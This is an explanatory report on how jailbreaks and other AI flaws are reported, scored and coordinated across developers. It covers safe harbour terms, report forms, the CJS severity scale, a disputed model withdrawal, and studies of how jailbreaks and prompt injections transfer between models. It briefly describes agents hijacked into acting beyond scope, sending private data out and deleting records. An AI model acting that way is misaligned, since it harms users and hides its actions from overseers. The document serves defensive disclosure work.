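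Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* summarises the paper's advice that developers should publish a policy with a broad scope, rules of engagement for testers, and an exception from liability for those who follow the rules. The paper provides legal wording that developers can adopt and a checklist to help testers work in good faith. It raises particular concerns about terms that forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". If read broadly, the first could cover almost any attempt to learn how a model's safeguards work, and the second could cover a program that sends a model the same question 500 times.

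The developer's main legal commitment is to take no legal action against a tester unless there is evidence that the tester broke the rules of engagement. This is a considerable improvement on "sole discretion", because the developer would have to identify a particular rule and have some evidence that the tester broke it. It also makes the wording of the rules more important, because a tester can show that they did not open other users' conversations but would find it much harder to show that they avoided "inappropriate" requests.

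### Whether malicious users could claim protection

Developers might fear that criminals whose accounts they close will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people do, not on who they are, and that a court or reviewer can examine their conduct afterwards. Someone who used a jailbreak to write fraudulent emails would have broken the rules, so the developer could still sue. Prosecutors could still bring charges because the developer's promise would not bind them.

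This reply is convincing for the legal half. Lawsuits come after the event, and a person who plans to commit fraud is unlikely to wait for a promise that the developer won't sue. The duty to report also helps to separate good-faith testers from criminals, because a criminal must either give the developer a full account of the jailbreak or fail a condition of the safe harbour.

The reply is weaker for the technical half, because a developer often has to decide about an account while the requests are still arriving. NextJenSecurity's *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research* (2026) notes that the core activities of researchers and attackers can look the same. If someone obtains usable instructions for a biological weapon and is later found to have acted in bad faith, they still have the instructions. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling researchers from attackers is the main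 difficulty, and that some exemptions may need review in advance.

The result of an appeals process depends on who appeals. Suppose a developer suspends 10,000 accounts for dangerous requests, and 50 of them belong to researchers. All 50 researchers appeal, and reviewers restore 45 of their accounts (90%). The reviewers also wrongly restore the accounts of 2% of the other users who appeal. If all 9,950 other users appealed, 199 would get their accounts back, over four times the number of researchers who did. If only one in 20 appealed, about 10 would. Asking for evidence that researchers can easily produce, such as a test plan registered beforehand, would discourage false appeals and make them easier to reject.

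Under a safe harbour, a developer can still use its filters to block dangerous answers for everyone while it reviews an account. For most subjects, including bias, privacy and ordinary jailbreaks, review after a suspension should be enough. For biological weapons and similar dangers, there is a good case for approving testers before they start, provided that someone other than the developer can also approve them.

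### Promises by developers and HackerOne

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the 2024 proposal by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and seven of his co-authors released an open letter supporting the proposal. In a blog post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they wrote that companies generally protected only security research, and named OpenAI and Cohere as exceptions. Cohere permitted adversarial attacks on its models but made no explicit legal promise, and the scope of OpenAI's promise remained unclear. Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models (large models that others build on) offered comprehensive protection.

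Anthropic's promise not to sue is part of a policy written for security research. According to CyberScoop, the policy defines good-faith research as testing information systems "for the sole purpose" of identifying a reportable vulnerability. That definition fits someone looking for leaked data much better than someone measuring political bias.

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, standard wording that any of its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. The protection extends to unintended outputs, attempts to bypass safeguards and other tests that the Justice Department's definition may not cover.

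HackerOne also says that a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and that it may not withdraw protection retroactively. If the company and the researcher disagree, they should look to best practice. But HackerOne names no arbitrator, so a disagreement they can't resolve could still end up in court.

Companies must opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbour, whereas its older safe harbour for security research applies to new programmes by default. Adopting the AI safe harbour does not add systems to a programme's scope. A company could therefore display the badge on its programme page while leaving its most important model out of scope, so a careful tester would check both the badge and the scope.

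HackerOne named no adopters in its announcement and does not appear to have published a list since. The announcement mentions Anthropic, General Motors and Goldman Sachs, but only as HackerOne customers. Without a list, it is hard to tell whether the framework has changed much for people who test the leading models.

The framework applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If the bank adopted it, the consultant would be protected from the bank, which had already given permission, but not from the model's developer unless the developer adopted it too.

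### The July 2026 guidance from government agencies

*Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) is joint advice from five agencies in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Japan, including CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. It was published on 15 July 2026 and is addressed to software manufacturers and providers of online services. It does not mention AI testing, but a company that offers a chatbot over the internet provides an online service.

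They recommend safe harbour wording and give a sample in which the supplier treats research as authorized if the researcher made a good-faith effort to follow its policy, and says it will "not recommend or pursue legal action related to your research". If a third party took legal action against the researcher, the supplier would make the authorization known. The sample requires only an effort to comply, which protects a researcher who makes an honest mistake. It contains no promise about accounts, so it corresponds to the legal half of the 2024 proposal.

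The agencies also advise against blanket non-disclosure agreements and arbitrary limits on what researchers may test. They want disclosure programmes to be open to the public regardless of nationality or age, except for people under government sanctions. The biology bounties differ sharply from this advice because they admit only approved applicants and bind them to secrecy indefinitely.

Some of the agencies' examples of activities that a supplier may prohibit would cause problems if an AI developer copied them unchanged. One is repeatedly accessing the system. Prohibiting this makes sense for ordinary software, because a researcher who has broken into a server once has shown that the vulnerability exists and doesn't need to do it again. But a tester has to repeat a jailbreak many times to learn whether it works in 5% or 50% of attempts. The agencies also want researchers to exploit a vulnerability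 only as far as necessary to confirm it, and an AI developer could apply that principle by allowing a stated number of attempts.

### Protection in the EU code of practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the code of practice for general-purpose AI published in July 2025, goes further than the agencies' sample. Developers that sign it agree to give independent external evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. They also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" for testing or publishing the findings, which covers both halves of the safe harbour.

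Evaluators must meet conditions similar to those Longpre and colleagues proposed. They may not deliberately disrupt the model without permission, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the developer's published disclosure procedure. The developer may not delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase a systemic risk.

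Thirty business days is about six weeks, slightly less than CERT/CC's 45 days and far less than the indefinite secrecy some bounties require. The exception could easily cover most biological jailbreaks, but a developer would at least need a reason related to the risk to invoke it.

The code's drafters expected only about 5 to 15 companies to have the obligations that this chapter addresses, and signing is voluntary. The promise against retaliation appears in a passage about evaluators whom developers select under published criteria, so it probably does not protect a stranger who finds a jailbreak at home on an ordinary account and who has the least protection elsewhere.

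### What a developer cannot promise

A company can waive its own right to sue a tester, but it cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. This matters most for tests whose output is illegal. In some countries, knowingly making a model generate certain images may be a crime whatever the purpose. Longpre and colleagues want governments to provide guidelines and, where appropriate, legal protection for such tests. Until they do, testers should not try to generate child abuse material to find out whether an image generator can produce it.

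A developer can tell a court that it authorized research on its model, but it cannot authorize an attack on another company's server. In a single test, an agent may open a website, read an email account and run code on a rented server, and the owner of each could have its own complaint. The safest course is to build the test from accounts and websites that the tester controls. Testers can face trade-secret claims as well as claims under computer-misuse and copyright law. *Running With Scissors* (2026), the blog of the disclosure project disclose.io, reports that a US federal judge ordered the deletion of published research on an iPhone exploit on trade-secret grounds.

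Foreign law adds uncertainty. NextJenSecurity advises researchers to check the law both where they live and where the company is headquartered. By its count, only four EU members, Belgium, Malta, the Netherlands and Portugal, have passed laws protecting security research, although the EU's Cyber Resilience Act encourages all members to address researchers' exposure to criminal liability. Such protection usually covers criminal prosecution but not civil lawsuits.

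Reforms under discussion in 2026 vary greatly in reach. According to *Running With Scissors*, a planned British defence would cover only about 300 of the country's 69,600 security researchers. Latvia was consulting on a safe harbour that would depend on the outcome of the research rather than the researcher's intent. Researchers would not have to prove their intent under such a rule, but a careful researcher whose work unexpectedly caused damage could lose protection. Either kind of law would also need to cover research on bias and other harmful behaviour in AI systems, or it would have the same gap as the American definition.

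## How to report an AI flaw and who judges its severity

Legal protection lets a tester look for flaws, but a developer can do little with a finding its staff cannot reproduce. For ordinary software, the details CERT/CC asks for usually let an engineer install the affected version, follow the tester's steps and see the same crash.

The same report can fail for a language model even if it is accurate, because the model's answers vary between attempts and its developer may have changed it without notice. The answers can also depend on settings the finder cannot see, such as the deployer's hidden instructions, the filters around the model and the amount of randomness. A report on the bank's chatbot could have all of these problems.

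Developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) that a model's name is not enough information to repair a flaw. Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or other companies' products. Developers also want to know the version, how the finder reached the model and where the finder was, since local law may matter. Most of the 12 reporting systems the team compared collect only the model's name or leave the other details to a free text box.

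### The standard AI flaw report

The 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which also proposed rules of engagement for testers, contains a standard form for reporting AI flaws. Some fields fill in automatically when the finder submits the report, and others are optional. Longpre and Appel list the form's main contents, which address the difficulties above.

| Field | Use for an AI system |
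|---|---|
| System | Identifies the product and model, which may belong to different companies |
| Timestamps | Let the developer look up which version and filters were running |
| Description of the flaw | Explains what the system did and why that is a problem |
| How to reproduce it | Gives the inputs and any settings the finder could see |
| Policies violated | Names the rule or promise that the behaviour contradicts |
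| Tags | Help the recipient decide which reports to handle first |
| Frequency | Shows how often the unwanted output appears for relevant prompts |

Timestamps matter more in an AI flaw report than in a software report because they may be the only way to identify a version that the developer replaced without notice. The policy field, where the finder names the promise that the system broke, is useful because many AI flaws involve no break-in. It lets the developer accept the facts and still dispute whether the promise applies to them.

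The paper recommends reporting how often any flaw in a model's outputs occurs, so the finder has to count the prompts that didn't trigger it as well as those that did.

### A sample report

Suppose that a recipe assistant called Ladle forgets which units its user prefers. The product and the figures are invented, but a finder could report the problem like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Ladle, shown as version 2.3; company website, free account, used from Ireland |
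| Timestamps | Tests on 3 March 2026, 14:00 to 17:30 UTC |
| Description | After a user asks for metric units, Ladle later switches to cups and ounces |
| How to reproduce it | Open a new conversation, ask for grams and millilitres, request ten recipes one after another, and check the tenth |
| Policy violated | The help page promises to keep a user's chosen units throughout a conversation |
| Tags | Low severity, no known harm, no use to an attacker |
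| Frequency | 34 of 200 conversations (17%) at the tenth recipe; 3 of 200 (1.5%) at the first |
| Unknown | Hidden instructions, randomness setting, whether other products built on the same model do this |
| Publication | Nothing published; the finder plans a blog post in 45 days |

The row for unknowns follows ISECOM's rule for testers. The row on publication is included because recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they want this information. They rank reports partly by whether the finder has gone public or is about to. Of the systems in Longpre and colleagues' comparison, only the CERT/CC and Google AI bounty forms collect it.

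If the 200 conversations were independent, the true rate at the tenth recipe is probably between 12% and 23% (95% confidence interval). The much lower rate at the first recipe suggests that conversation length contributes to the problem, so the engineers can start by investigating that.

The company can also use the error rate to check its repair. If the repair failed, five new conversations still have a 39% chance of showing no error (0.83⁵ ≈ 0.39), so a check that small could easily mislead. With 20 conversations, the chance falls to about 2%. If the engineers see no error in 20 conversations before any repair, they should suspect a difference in version or settings before they dismiss the report.

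### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, is an open-source tool for writing AI flaw reports and sending them to several organisations at once. Its designers examined 12 existing reporting systems and found that the forms ranged from seven fields (OpenAI's security form) to 53 (MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI). Only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports. Anyone who found a flaw in several companies' models had to fill in a different form for each company.

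The designers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. Finders wanted a short form, while recipients wanted enough detail to act. As a compromise, the form has six required fields and up to 30 in total, and shows finders only the questions relevant to their case.

A finder first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which further questions appear. A yes to the third stops the normal submission and brings up guidance on which authorities to contact, because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. For the Ladle report, all three answers would be no, so the flaw would presumably count as a hazard, the designers' term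 for conditions that may lead to an incident.

FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw, so the finder doesn't have to work out whether a problem counts as a security matter. It then suggests recipients from a list of dozens of developers, agencies, coordinators and databases. If the finder tags a model, the tool adds that model's developer to the suggestions. The finder chooses who gets the report, and the tool sends it by email or directly into the recipient's system. The tool formats reports in JSON-LD, which labels each piece of data so that other programs can sort them. By default it stores nothing on a server, and the finder can also download the report and send it privately.

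CERT/CC is one possible recipient, and some of its staff helped design the tool. A report sent there enters VINCE, but CERT/CC can decline it, and would almost certainly decline one about Ladle's muddled units. The consultant could use one form to report the bank's jailbreak to both CERT/CC and the model's developer, if the contract with the bank allows it.

Making a report easy to distribute increases the risk of a leak, which matters when the report contains a working jailbreak. If each of 20 recipients independently had a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18). Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collections of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, and they cite the lack of central storage as a safeguard. That prevents attackers from stealing a collection of reports from the tool's own server, but not from recipients' inboxes.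 Tiered release would be safer for a dangerous jailbreak, because only recipients who can block it would get the full method.

There is still little evidence that FLARE-AI works. During the consultation, security researchers used early prototypes to report real flaws they had already found. In structured feedback, they pointed out ambiguous terms, missing "unknown" options and the lack of a field for explaining uploaded files, and the designers made changes in response. These sessions were a good way to find mistakes in the form, but the participants had already agreed to write a report, so the sessions show little about whether the tool would persuade a reluctant finder to submit one.

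Longpre and colleagues leave the effects on reporting rates, triage and coordination to future research. A fairly simple experiment would randomly assign finders to use FLARE-AI or a developer's existing form, then compare how many reports from each form the developer's staff could reproduce.

### Trying a software score on a jailbreak

Once a developer has reproduced a flaw, it has to decide how urgent it is. For software, most organisations start from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which belongs to FIRST, an association of security response teams. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* says CVSS captures a vulnerability's main technical characteristics. CVSS produces a score from 0 to 10, and anyone who publishes a score must also publish the "vector string", a short code that shows which answers produced it.

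Version 3.1, which many published scores still use, combines how easy a vulnerability is to exploit with how much damage it does. Exploitability is

*E* = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*.

The four factors stand for where the attacker must be (*AV*), how complex the attack is (*AC*), what access the attacker already needs (*PR*), and whether another person has to do something, such as open a file (*UI*). Easier attacks get higher values. Damage depends on the loss of confidentiality *c*, integrity *i* and availability *a*, each of which is 0 for none, 0.22 for low or 0.56 for high:

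*D* = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *i*)(1 − *a*)].

The score is *E* + *D*, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. If *D* is zero, so is the score. A slightly different formula applies when the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component.

Log4Shell, a 2021 vulnerability in the logging software Log4j, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers without an account. *Worked Examples*, a guide to CVSS, lists Log4Shell's score as 10.0.

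The bank's jailbreak gets an arbitrary score, because the result depends on how the analyst classifies the bypassed safeguard. An attacker can use the jailbreak over the internet with an ordinary customer account, without special conditions or anyone else's help, so *E* = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 2.84. If it makes the chatbot explain how to commit fraud but exposes no data, alters nothing and leaves the service running, then *D* is zero and so is the score. But an analyst who counts the bypassed safeguard as a low loss of integrity gets 4.3, and one who counts it as a high loss gets 6.5.

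These scores would be the same whether the chatbot told a rude joke or gave instructions for a weapon. CVSS doesn't measure how much the answer helps someone who already has a search engine and other software, or how many forbidden requests the method works for. Its complexity factor concerns conditions outside the attacker's control, so it doesn't distinguish a prompt that anyone can copy from one that a specialist must spend weeks adjusting.

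CVSS has also drawn criticism as a measure of software vulnerabilities. Resilient Cyber reports that CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on it and now uses Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which CERT/CC developed. A CVSS base score does not reflect whether attackers are using a vulnerability or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. Scoring jailbreaks presents the same problem, since the same jailbreak is far more serious on a model that can change a company's production systems than on a customer service chatbot.

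The severity of a flaw in an agent may be better judged by the worst action the agent takes than by the text it produces. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a scale based on these actions. At level 0, the agent does only what its user asked or refuses the attacker's instruction. At level 6, it takes a series of increasingly serious steps, such as sending private content to an outsider and then deleting the record. On AgentDojo, a test of agents facing prompt injection, attacks had a success rate of zero against one defence by the usual count, but the scale revealed that an agent protected by it had still acted beyond its permitted scope. When a panel of language models graded the same records, their grades matched the scale closely, but they all tended to miss attacks that escalated over several steps.

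### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework

In mid-2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a scale made for jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work, are helping to develop it. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A grader scores four aspects of the jailbreak:

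- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 requires output at an expert's level, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the useful parts.
- **Breadth** is the number of distinct targets, tasks or kinds of attack for which the method works. A method that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
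- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known method into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the method.

If the capability gain is 0, the jailbreak is graded CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores determines a provisional level, which graders may raise but not lower. They might raise it if a single output is dangerous enough to need its own response, if a fix is unlikely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another open finding.

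Anthropic uses Log4Shell to illustrate capability gain. If a jailbroken model had discovered it in December 2021, assuming no other tool could have, the jailbreak would have been serious. A jailbreak that lets a model find it today is rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it. Log4Shell's CVSS score is 10.0 in both cases, because CVSS rates the flaw in the software, while CJS rates what the model adds.

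This baseline makes sense for judging a single model but could create a loophole across the industry. If two developers release equally capable models and both turn out to be easy to jailbreak, each can point to the other and argue that its own jailbreak adds nothing. The problem is realistic: *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, recounts that Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. Graders could close the loophole by including in the baseline only what other models do without a jailbreak.

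The discoverability score also needs clarification, because some jailbreaks qualify for both the full score and 0. A method gets the full score if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public, and 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. When both apply, the full score is safer, because other people can still find an easy method on their own.

CNAS proposes a similar test for the US government, based on universality, depth, "unlocks" and diffusion. Universality corresponds roughly to breadth and unlocks to capability gain, while diffusion covers how many people can obtain or reproduce the method. The main addition is depth, which distinguishes jailbreaks that work for a single answer from those that last through a long conversation or let an agent carry out a series of actions. Depth would be worth adding to CJS as a separate score, since a model that completes an attack is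 usually more dangerous than one that answers a question about it.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, has since also proposed a scale. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) reported in November that it resembles CVSS and rates capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. If the bank's jailbreak only explains fraud, neither CJS nor a version of it for other cyber risks would help, because Anthropic treats fraud without malware as outside its cyber safeguards.

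### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic developed its scale after a dispute that no existing standard could settle. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Three days later the US government used its export control powers to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched the models off for everyone.

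The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code that demonstrated an attack. The public did not at first know which jailbreak was involved. SiliconANGLE (2026) initially connected the order with a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute, then cited a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's finding had alarmed the Commerce Department. The institute had developed a jailbreak for single answers within hours. After two more days, the institute sometimes got Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack.

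Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* called the reported jailbreak narrow. Anthropic said it essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The government had supplied only verbal evidence. Anthropic argued that recalling models on such grounds would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. CNAS quotes the administration describing the source as a "highly credible trusted partner" and says the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic had not immediately fixed the jailbreak and disabled access.

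Anthropic published *Redeploying Fable 5* on 30 June 2026, the day the government lifted the controls. Anthropic had found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could produce the same attack demonstration. It had nevertheless trained a new filter, which blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

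If Anthropic's test results hold for everything the jailbreak makes possible, the jailbreak's capability gain is zero and it rates CJS-0. But the published tests cover only what the Amazon researchers happened to find, and a problem that every model can solve cannot show which model is strongest. A better test would use the jailbreak to look for vulnerabilities that the weaker models miss. Anthropic may well be right that the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but a comparison on easy vulnerabilities is weak evidence for that.

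There was a reasonable case for caution on 12 June. The model was three days old, its unfiltered version was unusually good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and outsiders could not know how far Amazon's method would extend. The British work showed that a jailbreak for single answers could develop into something more serious within days. A brief pause for testing would have been easier to defend than an order based on nationality, since the jailbreak works as well for American criminals as for foreign ones.

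The return of Fable 5 doesn't show who was right about severity, because Anthropic had both disputed the danger and changed the filter. According to Anthropic, researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Their assessment would have been more useful before the department restricted the model.

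### Whether developers should grade reports on themselves

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to developers grading jailbreaks of their own models, often by secret criteria. A finding that one developer puts in its highest category may barely interest another. Developers also like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, which gives them a motive to play down a successful attack. In the experience of Gleave's testing organisation, FAR.AI, developers listen to reports but dispute their severity and decide on their own when to make improvements.

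Finders, unlike developers, have a motive to overstate severity, since a severe finding earns them more money and attention. Testing organisations also gain if developers must take outside reports more seriously. These interests are a reason to check everyone's judgement, but they don't show that developers grade too low. Fable 5 is likewise a poor example of bias. Anthropic had a lot at stake when it called the jailbreak minor, but it also produced evidence for its view.

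Developers can reply that they hold the data and the expertise. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, partly so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and this may let it check whether anyone else has used a reported method. It can also run the same requests on a model with fewer safeguards to see what the filters were blocking. It knows which requests it blocks only as a precaution. Fable 5's filters deliberately block many tasks that are probably harmless, so an outsider who gets one through might overestimate the danger. Anthropic puts Amazon's finding in this category.

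This reply is stronger for questions about the model and its use than for the other things a grader must know. The finder knows better how much work the jailbreak took. People who monitor criminal forums are more likely to know whether it is already circulating, and independent security specialists can judge whether its output would help a competent attacker. The rule that graders may not lower a CJS level offers limited protection, because a developer that scores its own case can choose low numbers before adding them up.

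Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome CJS and want developers to publish similar criteria for other dangers, in enough detail for a specialist to apply them. Under their proposal, a finder who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and such decisions would appear in published statistics. Barton-Cooper and Gleave eventually want a central body that receives reports to do the grading.

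Resilient Cyber would also take control of the scale away from developers and preferably give it to a standards group such as OWASP, a software security non-profit. Its author helped found OWASP's own AI scoring project, so this preference isn't neutral either. CNAS would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency run the assessment. Government graders could demand classified evidence and expert help, but after the events of June, developers may doubt that a government that can also withdraw their products will grade them impartially.

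Developers could supply the evidence without deciding the final severity grade. The independent panel that Cattell and colleagues proposed could grade flaws instead, since it could see confidential data. To check for bias, the developer and an outside expert could score the same jailbreaks separately and then compare results. If they disagreed on ten cases and the developer gave the lower score in at least nine, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because this would happen only about 1% of the time if each were equally likely to give the lower score.

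## Who should coordinate when a flaw affects several developers

An attack that works on one language model often works on others, especially if their developers trained them in similar ways. Researchers call this transfer, and it complicates disclosure because a finder who tells only one company leaves the others exposed. According to Carnegie Mellon University, reports of AI flaws often go to a single vendor. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the university's AI security team, says finders don't check whether every other vendor's product has the same weakness.

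### How often attacks transfer

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how well jailbreaks transfer between 150 small language models. They started with 75 models, three trained separately on each of 25 collections of text. They made two versions of each model by giving it the same safety training with the examples in a different order, then tried each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times on every version.

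They counted a prompt as reliable against a model if it worked at least nine times in ten. A prompt that was reliable against one model was also reliable against another:

- 75% of the time if both models came from the same original training run;
- 61% of the time if they came from separate runs on the same text;
- 59% of the time if they had learned from different text.

Even a model compared with itself would score below 100%, because a prompt that works 90% of the time has only about a 68% chance of succeeding at least 18 times in 20. On the other hand, competitors' models probably have less in common than these 150, which all shared one design and one set of safety training data. The 150 models were also far smaller than commercial ones, and the software that judged their answers missed many refusals.

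Ruth Appel, quoted in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), expects flaws to transfer between systems with similar training data or architecture. For jailbreaks, the results of Chang and colleagues suggest that training data plays at most a small role. Whether one model was trained to imitate another may matter more. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports that as a model got better at copying another's answers, a process called distillation, jailbreaks written for the copy became more likely to work on the original. Knowing which models learned from which would help a coordinator, but developers seldom publish this.

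Tests on commercial models show that attacks can transfer much better from more resistant models to less resistant ones than the other way round. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models. The organisers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Of the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded against nine models. Contestants could carry ideas from one model to the next, so the results may overstate how well attacks transfer.

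*APort Vault* (2026), a test of AI agents that make payments, found that attacks carried over from one model to another far less. In three of its settings, 83 of 2,809 attacks made at least one of 14 models send money without permission. Of those 83, 43 worked on only one model and none worked on more than five. A company could therefore probably avoid a known attack by switching models, but switching would not protect it against attacks in general.

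Because the results vary this much, someone has to test each reported attack on other models to find out which developers to warn. If an attack works on a very resistant model, the warning should go to the widest group of developers.

### A jailbreak in four models

Suppose the bank lets its consultant report the jailbreak, which works on four models. Three run only on their developers' servers, including the one behind the bank's chatbot, and the fourth has public weights. The dates below are invented, but the schedule combines CERT/CC's 45-day limit with Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal to notify all affected developers at the same time.

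| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The consultant sends the report to a coordinator, which tries the method on other models |
| 5 | The coordinator sends the full method to all four developers and to a government institute, with the publication date |
| 12 | Companies that host the public model or build on it get a warning and advice on filtering, but no working prompt |
| 15–40 | The developers install filters, and the consultant tests them with variations of the attack |
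| 45 | The coordinator and the consultant publish a general description |

The coordinator should do the testing because the consultant may have no account with the other developers, or may have accepted terms that forbid testing. All the developers should be told at the same time because one that hears first may visibly change its filters or announce a fix, and attackers could then try the method on models whose developers know nothing about it. If criminals are already using the jailbreak against one model, it makes sense to tell its developer first, since that developer needs the warning most urgently.

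Each developer may ask for more time, but none should have a veto over the publication date. If each of the three companies with hosted models has an 80% chance of installing a filter by day 45, and these chances are independent, all three will be ready only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). A coordinator that waited for everyone would regularly let the slowest company set the date. It could instead publish on time and leave out anything that would help attackers against the late developer's model. CERT/CC considers reporters free to publish earlier, but the consultant's contract with the bank may forbid it.

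The fourth developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded, so an embargo beyond day 45 would do little for those people. The developer can still protect new users by releasing a corrected version and asking download sites to stop offering the old one.

Anyone with the weights can train away this model's refusals, so a determined attacker may not need the jailbreak for it. However, attackers can also refine the method on a private copy, where no developer sees their attempts, and then use it on the other three models, which are hosted. This is a good reason to keep the working prompt restricted after day 45.

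The coordinator should also look for models that other companies have made by further training the public model. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, models from the same original training run had by far the most similar weaknesses. They tested this mainly on models given identical safety training, so a model that a company has changed heavily may share fewer of the weaknesses.

### The proposed coordinators

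Several bodies could coordinate such a case, and some already do part of the work. In 2023 Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposed that developers disclose significant risks and remedies to each other, and announced a pilot with other companies. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, has organised a similar exchange since March 2025. Longpre and Appel want a new Disclosure Coordination Center that routes standard flaw reports to everyone affected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house for jailbreaks. CERT/CC or a government institute could also take on a larger role.

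| Coordinator | Who sees reports | Who pays | Why developers would act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers themselves (Anthropic's proposal) | Other developers | Each developer | Goodwill |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its six members | Industry | Mutual benefit |
| Disclosure Coordination Center | Affected companies and agencies, later the public | Open | Eventual publication |
| Independent clearing house | Affected developers and government bodies | Developers pay the bounties; the rest is open | Published repair times |
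| CERT/CC | Affected vendors, later the public | Mainly the US government | Publication after 45 days |
| Government institute | The institute and whomever it chooses | Taxpayers | Other government powers |

The Disclosure Coordination Center would have the widest reach. Longpre and Appel propose that it send reports to data providers, developers, sites that distribute models, app makers and government agencies. It would also set the disclosure period for sensitive flaws and help settle requests for extensions. This suits the example well, because the companies that use the public model would also hear about the jailbreak. According to Stanford HAI, the team was discussing a pilot with partners in April 2025.

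Barton-Cooper and Gleave give their clearing house four functions. It would accept reports year-round from people whose identity it has checked, grade them on a common scale, coordinate the repair and disclosure, and reward and credit the finder. During the repair, it could host shared data for developers to use in training their filters. Afterwards, it would publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the developer took to fix them.

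The identity checks would exclude finders who want to stay anonymous, as CERT/CC allows them to. The checks are easier to justify for biological weapons than for most other subjects. Because the developers would pay the bounties, the clearing house could be reluctant to criticise them unless each company commits its money for several years and can't withdraw it after a bad grade.

The Frontier Model Forum has the advantage of already existing. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that members may share: weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as known attackers, and dangerous capabilities. By February 2026 the members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, according to *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier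 AI Risks* (2026) credits the exchange with concrete safety improvements but gives no examples or numbers.

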